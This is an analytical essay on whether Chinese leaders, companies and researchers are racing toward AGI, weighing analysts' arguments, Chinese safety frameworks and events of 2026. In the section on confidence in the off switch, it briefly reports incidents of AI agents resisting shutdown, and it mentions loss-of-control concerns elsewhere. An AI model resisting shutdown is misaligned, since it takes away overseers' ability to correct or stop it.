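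People in China have good reasons to be careful in public. The engineer in afraw's interview says the Party's propaganda department in Hangzhou must approve DeepSeek's external communications. He attributes this mainly to competition between regions for successful companies, but the requirement could discourage bold predictions whatever its purpose. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a discussion on LessWrong, someone writing as a Chinese person says that "weird ideas are penalized a lot more harshly here".

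The engineer's account is evidence, though from only one person, that fear of punishment isn't the main cause of the difference. If it were, Chinese people should sound more like Americans when they speak anonymously, but he withheld his name and employer and still said that hardly anyone in the industry believed in AGI.

The limits also seem to apply more to politics than to AGI. Sacks notes that rules from 2023 require public chatbots to follow "core socialist values". But Alibaba's Wu has promoted superintelligence at a conference, and *People's Daily* has printed Zeng Yi's warnings about it. Censorship probably prevents protests against the government's AI policy more than it prevents discussion of AGI. It may also have helped the 2026 change spread, because the subject became safer for everyone else once Xi had mentioned loss of control.

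### Confidence in the off switch

Officials may also trust the state to shut down a rogue AI, as The Straits Times suggests. CNA writes in its introduction to a Reuters report on the subject that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". This confidence could explain why officials worry less about losing control, but it can't explain why they talk less about AGI, because someone who was sure they could switch off an AGI would have one less reason not to build it.

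Chinese regulators do not seem to fully share this confidence. Thorbecke reports that their September 2026 safety framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about the possibility that it could exceed human control. According to Sacks, the drafters were responding to recent incidents, including AI agents that resisted being shut down. Officials elsewhere in the government, who outnumber the regulators who wrote the framework, may still trust that AI can be switched off.

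### Philosophy and religion

The Straits Times' summary of its article also gives a cultural reason: Chinese people see AI as part of nature, whereas Westerners have a tradition of imagining the apocalypse. The engineer similarly argues that Chinese philosophy does not encourage "technological faith", and that belief in AGI requires a kind of messianism. His interviewer, Afra, compares the way some Western AI leaders talk about AGI to religious fervour.

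These ideas are hard to test because they can fit almost any result. For example, someone could credit a belief in harmony with nature if Chinese officials ignored superintelligence, or if they banned it to avoid disturbing that harmony. The idea also implies that well over a billion people share one attitude, and it is hard to reconcile with Zeng and Sun's survey, in which most respondents saw strong AI as a risk to human existence.

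If a centuries-old tradition explained Chinese views, they should be fairly stable, but official language on loss of control became much stronger in the two years to 2026. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reported that the change had already begun. Chinese safety researchers also work on the same dangers as Western ones and have arrived at broadly similar defences, according to *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI.

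A narrower cultural explanation is more believable. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk told Thompson that many people building AI in the West grew up on novels about a utopia after AGI, such as those of Iain M. Banks, and think they are building that future. Because this claim is about particular people and books, a researcher could check it by asking those people. It could explain little about the engineer in China, whose favourites are *Westworld* and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

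Recent experience with technology may shape Chinese views of AI more than ancient philosophy does. Zhang Yutong said that 85% of Chinese people consider self-driving cars safe, and connected this to earlier waves of technology such as smartphones and electric cars. People who have seen new technology improve their lives may be slower to expect disaster from AI.

### No comparable movement

In Britain and the United States, a network of philosophers, programmers and donors had been arguing about the dangers of superintelligence for years before ChatGPT. Some of its members went into government. Jason Matheny, who worked on the 2022 chip controls, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

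China has had no movement of that size. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, later joined by well-connected figures such as Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying. A few respected insiders can get a sentence into a government framework without first persuading millions of people, which may help explain why official documents contain serious warnings but the public debates them very little.

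The lack of such a movement also helps explain why AGI became a standard topic in Washington but not in Beijing. But that lack may itself be due to the difficulty of organising independent campaigns in China, and to the fact that many officials would see foreign money for one as an attempt to slow the country down.

### Distrust of American motives

Chinese officials have some grounds for that suspicion. Some Americans who warned about AI, including Matheny, also helped restrict China's access to chips. The LessWrong writer asks readers to imagine a scientist telling a friend in the Politburo that "a few fringe scientists in the US" want treaties to limit AI, while Washington is trying to cripple Chinese AI.

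Distrust explains why the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown so quickly, but not why Chinese officials discuss AGI less. A government that expected its rival to use AGI against it should be more interested in AGI. Despite their distrust, officials also worried about AI themselves. They published the new safety framework in the same month they rejected Amodei's proposal, which suggests that they objected to his terms more than to the idea that AI could be dangerous. Lim notes that Amodei had presented AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, which made the proposal even harder for Beijing to accept.

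### The climate comparison

In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan describes an earlier case, climate change, in which China came to take a foreign warning seriously. In the 1980s and 1990s, China's peak electricity demand often exceeded supply by 10% to 20%. Chinese negotiators resisted binding emissions limits, arguing that rich countries had caused the problem. Some commentators in China wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back.

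Chan thinks the turning point was a study of how climate change affected China. Twelve government agencies worked on it for four years, and in 2006 they reported that climate change was already threatening the country's food supply and ecosystems. In 2011 the government made clean technology a central part of its Five-Year Plan. Public claims that climate change was a hoax stopped, possibly because of censorship. Chan concludes that Chinese leaders will take AI risks more seriously if they see them as a domestic problem, and that they do not have to believe in AGI first.

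Sacks says Chinese AI regulation often follows incidents in China. When Baidu deployed a fleet of driverless taxis in Wuhan, protests by taxi drivers got the leadership's attention, and courts have since ruled for people who lost their jobs to AI. An accident caused by a Chinese model might therefore influence the Chinese government more than another open letter from California would.

In 2007, a year after the climate study, President Hu Jintao was still telling rich countries to cut their emissions first. Chinese leaders could likewise become convinced that AI is dangerous but reject a treaty with the United States if its limits seemed to preserve an American lead.

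The parallel has other weaknesses. Climate policy gave China industries it wanted anyway, and Eco-Business' *How climate became China's strategy for survival and security* attributes the change mainly to China's own survival and security. Solar panels earn money and reduce oil imports. Tests for dangerous models might support a small industry, but deciding not to build a powerful model would bring in nothing.

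The 2006 climate study could cite droughts that had already happened as evidence, but nobody can measure the damage from a superintelligence that does not exist. Smaller accidents with AI agents may serve as a substitute if officials accept them as early signs of something worse. China took five years to get from the climate study to the 2011 plan, and AI could improve a great deal over a similar period.

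## Is China racing to AGI?

Some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI quickly, but the central government has not organised a national race to it. Analysts give conflicting answers partly because they are looking at different people, and partly because the word "racing" combines four claims:

- Chinese leaders, companies or scientists want AGI.
- They think it is near.
- The state is concentrating money, chips and talent on it.
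- Their aim is to beat the United States.

The American Moon programme of the 1960s met all four conditions. The government wanted a landing, expected it within the decade, spent about 4% of the federal budget on NASA at the peak, and was determined to arrive before the Soviet Union. Most governments would like a cure for cancer, but wanting one does not by itself mean they are racing for it.

Chinese opinions differ widely on whether AGI is near. Baidu's Robin Li thought it would take until at least 2034, a forecast CNBC (2026) contrasts with Elon Musk's earlier prediction of 2026. Liang Wenfeng's estimate of "two, five or ten years", counted from 2024, gives a range of 2026 to 2034. Gao Wen, who runs the Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI", but that transition could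 take decades. ChinaTalk, which quotes Gao, found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon.

### The case that China is racing

In May 2025, William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of CSET called DeepSeek's success "confirmation" of a race between China and the United States. They reasoned that DeepSeek wants AGI and that other Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government share its goal. They added that China has several ways to reach AGI, including better algorithms and AI that learns by acting, so a shortage of chips need not stop it. Later that year, *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) described a nationwide move towards robots, drones and other AI-equipped machines as a critical pathway to AGI.

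There is good evidence that some state-funded institutes want AGI. But two countries can both want AGI without racing for it, and the claim that the national government shares DeepSeek's goal goes beyond what is in the government's own plans.

The Chinese government's support for several routes to AGI looks more like ordinary science funding, which spreads money across ideas that may take decades to work, than like a race. A race can also involve several routes. The Manhattan Project developed both uranium and plutonium bombs because nobody knew which would be ready first, and it built enormous factories for both. The Chinese government has announced nothing on that scale for any route to AGI.

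Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation goes further than CSET. In October 2025 he called AGI a "top-priority project" for the Party and said the Party's strategy has two inseparable parts, frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy. He cites local AGI programmes, a centre for AGI software that the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened in 2024, and Xi's speeches on AI in 2018 and 2025.

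Most of the argument depends on the further premise that Party leaders include AGI when they call for "frontier" breakthroughs. Johnson says Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions" although the speech did not use the term. If officials' statements are evidence for the theory whether or not they mention AGI, it is hard to see what could count against it. Johnson also writes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term for AGI, shortly after quoting that term from the 2017 plan.

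The idea that the state directs companies towards this goal is also doubtful. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society commentary, Graylin says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. If Beijing had been organising a race to AGI, it would presumably have known what the leading Chinese company was doing.

Johnson is more convincing about the two pillars, since a government can want both frontier research and wide use, and the AI+ plan supports both. He also forecast that Beijing would soon set more targets for computing, model capability and agents. So far this has come true mainly for the use of agents, since the published national targets do not cover model capability.

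### The case that it is not

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reached the opposite conclusion in September 2025, in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. They give four reasons:

- Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think present methods are promising but probably inadequate.
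- Top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target.
- There is no sign of a huge investment like the Manhattan Project.
- The government wants AI mainly to help the economy move away from low-cost exports.

These reasons count against the claims that China's leaders think AGI is near and that the state is concentrating resources on it. They are weaker evidence on whether anyone in China wants AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say only that it is unclear whether top leaders see AGI as desirable. They also conclude that the race is between American companies, but a start-up in Beijing can join that race without the government's help.

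AEI's Will Rinehart draws a similar conclusion from the Politburo's April 2025 study session, with its "application-oriented" headline, and from the annual meetings of the national legislature. In 2023, some delegates to the legislature wanted a huge national effort to build AGI, but in 2024 most saw it as a distant goal with little connection to China's economic problems. This suggests that the excitement after ChatGPT faded quickly. The change was not permanent, though, as the legislature approved a plan to explore AGI in 2026.

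Rinehart also recounts that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked at a Washington event why AI had not destabilised US-China relations more. If Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI, Krejsa said, he should find even a slight American lead "nearly intolerable". Xi may not believe the laboratories, or he may expect Chinese companies to catch up within months, or trust China's nuclear weapons to deter an American government with better AI. His apparent calm is therefore only modest evidence that he doubts AGI is coming.

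According to a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment study, Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth, depending on how confident leaders felt about Chinese technology and how well the economy was doing. DeepSeek raised their confidence while the economy was weak. These two factors had not pushed policy in opposite directions since 2017, so past behaviour was an unusually poor guide to what Beijing would do next. This is a reason to be careful with any snapshot of Chinese policy.

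Qian takes a position between the two camps, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is near and will transform the world. She sees curiosity in the 2026 Five-Year Plan and in the growing influence of scientists who want AGI, but thinks top policymakers have plenty of more immediate problems for AI to solve.

Her label fits the central government well. She also predicts that if Beijing decides to race, it will not rush to build the software-only system that American laboratories have in mind, because Chinese scientists expect AGI to need contact with the physical world. That prediction is less certain, because officials who had decided to race would probably support whatever was working, and by late 2026 Zhipu was openly betting on software.

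### Does China have to choose between AGI and diffusion?

Several analysts think that Americans who ask about AGI are focused on the wrong competition. They expect diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy, to determine which country gains more from AI.

Kyle Chan of Brookings describes Chinese companies as racing in three other directions: efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into physical products. On adoption, he notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face. For physical products, he cites driverless taxis, delivery drones, and companies trying to make humanoid robots by the thousand. He attributes this approach to limited chips and money, and to government policy.

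Chan's description is accurate, but it doesn't show that the companies have given up on AGI. A more efficient model leaves more computing power for research, and a popular one attracts talented staff. A company could compete in all three of the races he describes to prepare for a race to AGI.

Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard make the fullest argument for diffusion. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen explains that a better model does not spread through an economy by itself. The companies that apply it need financing, and factories have to be willing to try unfinished robots. In China, central plans push local governments to help, and state investors supply much of the money. Carmakers such as BYD and Geely have already signed contracts for humanoid robots. Chen concludes that the decisive contest may be over which country can put AI to productive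 use faster.

Chen's example is Tesla, which has arguably the world's best self-driving system but still needed years of factory work to mass-produce cars at a competitive price. This is a good argument about the AI of 2026 but a weaker one about AGI, because an AGI, unlike a self-driving system, could negotiate with suppliers and redesign a production line. Somebody would still have to build the factories, so AGI would probably speed up diffusion but not make it instant.

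An interviewer asked Chen what evidence might show that AGI was a more important path than diffusion after all. Chen replied that the two were not contradictory. Chen called frontier breakthroughs arguably the most important early influence on diffusion and said a model that understood the physical world would help robots enormously. On this view, even a government that cares only about diffusion has a reason to fund frontier research.

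AGI research and diffusion compete mainly for chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 70,000 to answer customers' questions, leaving 30,000 for research. An American company can use revenue from customers to buy another 50,000 next year, so diffusion helps pay for AGI research. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips at any price has to choose between serving customers and doing research. American export controls therefore make the choice harder in China than in the United States.

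This pressure may be easing. Chen says Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for AI chips rose from less than 10% before the 2022 controls to nearly 50% three years later. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the World AI Conference, describes the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Laboratories still want better chips, and their engineers lose time adapting models to Chinese chips.

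### One fact, two readings

ChinaTalk's essay of early 2025 is a staged debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Sceptic, who doubts it. They agree on most of the facts but draw different conclusions from them:

| Fact | The Believer's reading | The Sceptic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025 | The state was recognising a company that wants AGI | Leaders meet many companies, and hardware makers got the best seats |
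| The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for AI | It was a serious commitment, made in front of every major ministry | It comes to $28 billion a year for the whole field, against a planned $100 billion for the American Stargate project |
| Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said China would not join in "unrestrained international competition" | He wanted to calm Washington | He meant it |
| Baidu waited months for permission to release its Ernie chatbot to the public | A government can believe in AGI and still be cautious | A government in a race would not hold up its own companies |

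Nobody in China was then building a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, as American companies were. The Believer blames export controls and argues that Chinese companies would build such clusters if they had the chips. The Sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for ten such clusters. In the Sceptic's view, these chips were scattered among smaller clusters, many of them underused, because no investor believed in AGI enough to bring them together.

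The Sceptic's arithmetic is too simple. If a typical Chinese chip had a third of the power of an American one, matching a cluster of 100,000 American chips would take 300,000 Chinese chips, and a million would be enough for only three such clusters. The chips also belonged to many different owners. A start-up that believed in AGI could not simply collect them, but the state could have tried to. The absence of such clusters is therefore better evidence about the government than about the companies.

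The absence of a large cluster is stronger evidence that the government was sceptical of AGI than that companies were, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose there was a 95% chance of seeing no large cluster if nobody believed in AGI, and an 80% chance if companies believed in it but couldn't get the chips. Someone who began with even odds should now be only 54% confident that the companies were sceptical, because 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54. The government could have pooled chips, so suppose the chance of no cluster was only 30% if it believed in AGI. The same calculation then gives 76% confidence that the government was sceptical.

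In September 2026 Zhipu ran a model on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, which 澎湃新闻 called a cluster, so the Sceptic's statement is out of date. But Zhipu was using the chips to serve customers. Many copies of a small model can answer questions separately, in different buildings, whereas the chips that train one large model have to exchange results constantly. The Believer can say that Chinese companies build large clusters once they have the chips, and the Sceptic can say that this one was for diffusion.

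ChinaTalk decided that the Sceptic had the better case, especially on government policy. It said its verdict would change if the government or major investors started "radically centralizing resources" while speaking differently in public. By late 2026 official language had changed, but resources remained dispersed. By October, according to Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, three big companies from other parts of the technology industry had begun developing large language models. Osawa compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all starting to build models from scratch. A government that wanted to concentrate scarce chips on AGI would have good reason to discourage such newcomers.

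### How Americans use the race

American officials and companies have used the claim of a race to support a wide range of policies. Axios reporters quoted in Transformer wrote in January 2025 that every move by President Biden's team "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China and then proposed limits on other countries' access to American AI technology.

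The Wire China essay says American companies used the same argument to ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. OpenAI warned that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". These requests may be reasonable, but each needs its own justification. New power stations, for example, might help an American company build AGI sooner whether or not China is racing.

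President Trump's administration was at first more doubtful about AGI, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, but continued to talk of an AI race that only one country could win. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump promised in a September 2026 speech to encourage AI instead of reining it in. In the same speech, according to the French report *Donald Trump dénonce les tentatives de contrôle de l'IA*, he stressed the importance of winning the race. His case for speed did not depend on showing that China wanted AGI in particular.

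Some policy research also starts by assuming that China is pursuing AGI. CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, divides the future into four phases, beginning with one in which "both states are pursuing AGI". In the later phases, one country gets close, succeeds alone, or is joined by the other. This is a sensible way to plan for a dangerous possibility, but the first phase is not evidence of what Beijing is doing now.

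Thompson says he often hears people in the AI industry argue that America must slow down before AI escapes human control, but can't unless China does too. They believe China won't slow down, so they conclude that America can't.

This argument depends more on what terms Beijing would accept for a slowdown than on whether China is racing to AGI, and the only way to learn those terms is to negotiate. China might refuse a slowdown that kept its companies behind even if it had no interest in AGI, and it might accept one even if it were racing, provided inspectors could check that the Americans had stopped too.

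The urgency comes mainly from the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. Graylin points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He also says the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. But these examples don't rule out an intelligence explosion, in which a lead of three months might be enough.

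Graylin thinks Americans are also wrong to use the prisoner's dilemma as their model. In a single round of that game, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does. He prefers the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together and eat for a month, or separately catch hares that last a week each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

If the other hunter will help with probability *p*, going for the stag yields 4*p* weeks of food on average, while a hare yields one week. Hunting the stag makes sense when *p* is above a quarter, so two rivals with only moderate trust could still cooperate. In Graylin's comparison, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is hunting alone while China collects hares by spreading practical AI. But many of the people he wants to persuade believe one country can build superintelligence alone, and if they are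 right, the stag hunt is the wrong model.

Talk of a race can also help create one. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his programming ability within a year. Liu says slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would continue, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially does not want Anthropic to control AGI, and compares that outcome to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

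Liu's post is the clearest evidence in this debate of a Chinese AI researcher who wants to stop an American company from winning. His reasons for joining the race are competition between companies and distrust of Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to keep China behind. The post doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree, but Zhang found that online comments were overwhelmingly supportive.

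### Interests and blind spots

Most of the analysts have a reason to prefer the answer they give. Transformer names CSET and the research organisation RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and notes that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with AI risk, funded both. Hannas and Chang also want the United States to monitor Chinese AI more closely, and such monitoring seems more urgent if China is racing.

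On the other side, Ó hÉigeartaigh works on AI governance and wants cooperation with Beijing, which is easier to recommend if there is no race. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. Rinehart thinks that American attention to AGI research and regulation may hold back the use of AI. A China that has chosen adoption is a useful example for his argument.

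These interests help predict which facts an analyst will leave out, but they don't show that anyone is wrong. Hannas and his colleagues say little about how small the state's AGI programmes are, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say little about what Chinese founders want. Helen Toner's more cautious reading of the Politburo's AI session shows that CSET's funding did not produce a single view there.

An essay in American Affairs criticises Americans for judging the contest by their own standards, such as test scores, the size of data centres and dates for AGI. It warns that China became an industrial rival by selling good-enough products at very low prices, and that Americans could miss the same thing happening in AI. They can also miss things by listening only for American terms, which Qian warns against.

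Chinese analysts misread Americans too. According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing study company accounts and opinion polls to explain American behaviour, and look for signs of a coordinated plot against China. They often miss how sincerely some Americans believe in AGI, and how much Americans disagree with each other. A Chinese text that CSET translated treats American stories about AI as a tool of competition. It argues that these stories draw the world's capital to the United States by raising confidence in American companies and lowering it elsewhere. Officials who accepted this view would see Amodei's warnings as advertising, and might decide to ignore them.

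### What changed in 2026

The events of 2026 helped and hurt every position:

| Position | What strengthened it | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| CSET: China pursues AGI by several routes | The Five-Year Plan names AGI alongside agents and embodied AI | The most impressive advances came from language models |
| Jamestown: AGI is central to strategy | AGI entered the national plan | The plan only promises to "explore" it and gives no budget |
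| The Wire China and AEI: development and adoption come first | National targets still measure the use of AI | Top-level planning now includes AGI |
| Brookings: China is running other races | Companies kept releasing cheap, open models | Zhipu announced that it would put AGI ahead of short-term sales |
| Chen and Rithmire: diffusion is decisive | DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips | Investors paid billions for a share in DeepSeek's frontier research |
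| Qian: Beijing is AGI-curious | "Explore" describes curiosity rather than conviction | Chinese companies turned openly to the software route |

The biggest change was in what companies said and did, which made the claim that Chinese actors want AGI much stronger. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute described himself to Thompson as an "outlier" for thinking Chinese firms were more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most people believed. He was probably right about the firms. AGI was a stated goal in both Zhipu's "Touch High" plan, described in TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), and DeepSeek's fundraising.

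Even Tencent, which had said little about AGI, hired a chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, who wants to pursue it. In June, he said his personal goal was to establish a "long-term AGI organization" in China. CNBC presents him as an example of people returning from Silicon Valley with its vision of AI. But Deng (2026) reports in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* that Yao was not worried about being behind. He does not seem to think that China must reach AGI first.

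There was less evidence that the state wanted to beat the United States to AGI. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts a July Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits would suggest that officials see the best models as strategic assets, but not necessarily as steps toward AGI, since a model that finds flaws in other countries' software is valuable either way.

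In November 2026, jacquesthibs described Chinese AI companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect AGI but not superintelligence. The writer calls this an impression, suspects this outlook affects how the companies think about risk, and warns that opinion could shift quickly.

The description fits some companies better than the whole industry. It fits Yao, who finds self-improving AI unremarkable, but not Alibaba's Wu Yongming, who in 2025 called superintelligence the ultimate goal, or Zhipu, which says it researches superintelligence. An opinion article in Yicai Global in August 2026 said that the world's leading laboratories were turning their attention from AGI to superintelligence, though it described many obstacles.

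The distinction still matters because it affects how much anyone loses by coming second. If AI levels off near human ability, a company that arrives six months late can sell nearly the same product for less. Chorzempa says Chinese laboratories see themselves as "fast followers" who can also build on American work on alignment and security. That plan is reasonable for a company that expects AI to stop at AGI. If AI instead starts improving itself rapidly, the leader may be too far ahead to catch within those six months, and the American safety methods a follower adopts might no longer work.

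A government that stopped believing it could safely come second would have to hurry. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst whom Qian quotes, was relieved in December 2025 that China did not seem AGI-pilled, but feared what would happen if it changed its mind late. He said that the later a country starts, the more it has to sacrifice, and that "dangerous outcomes are very possible".
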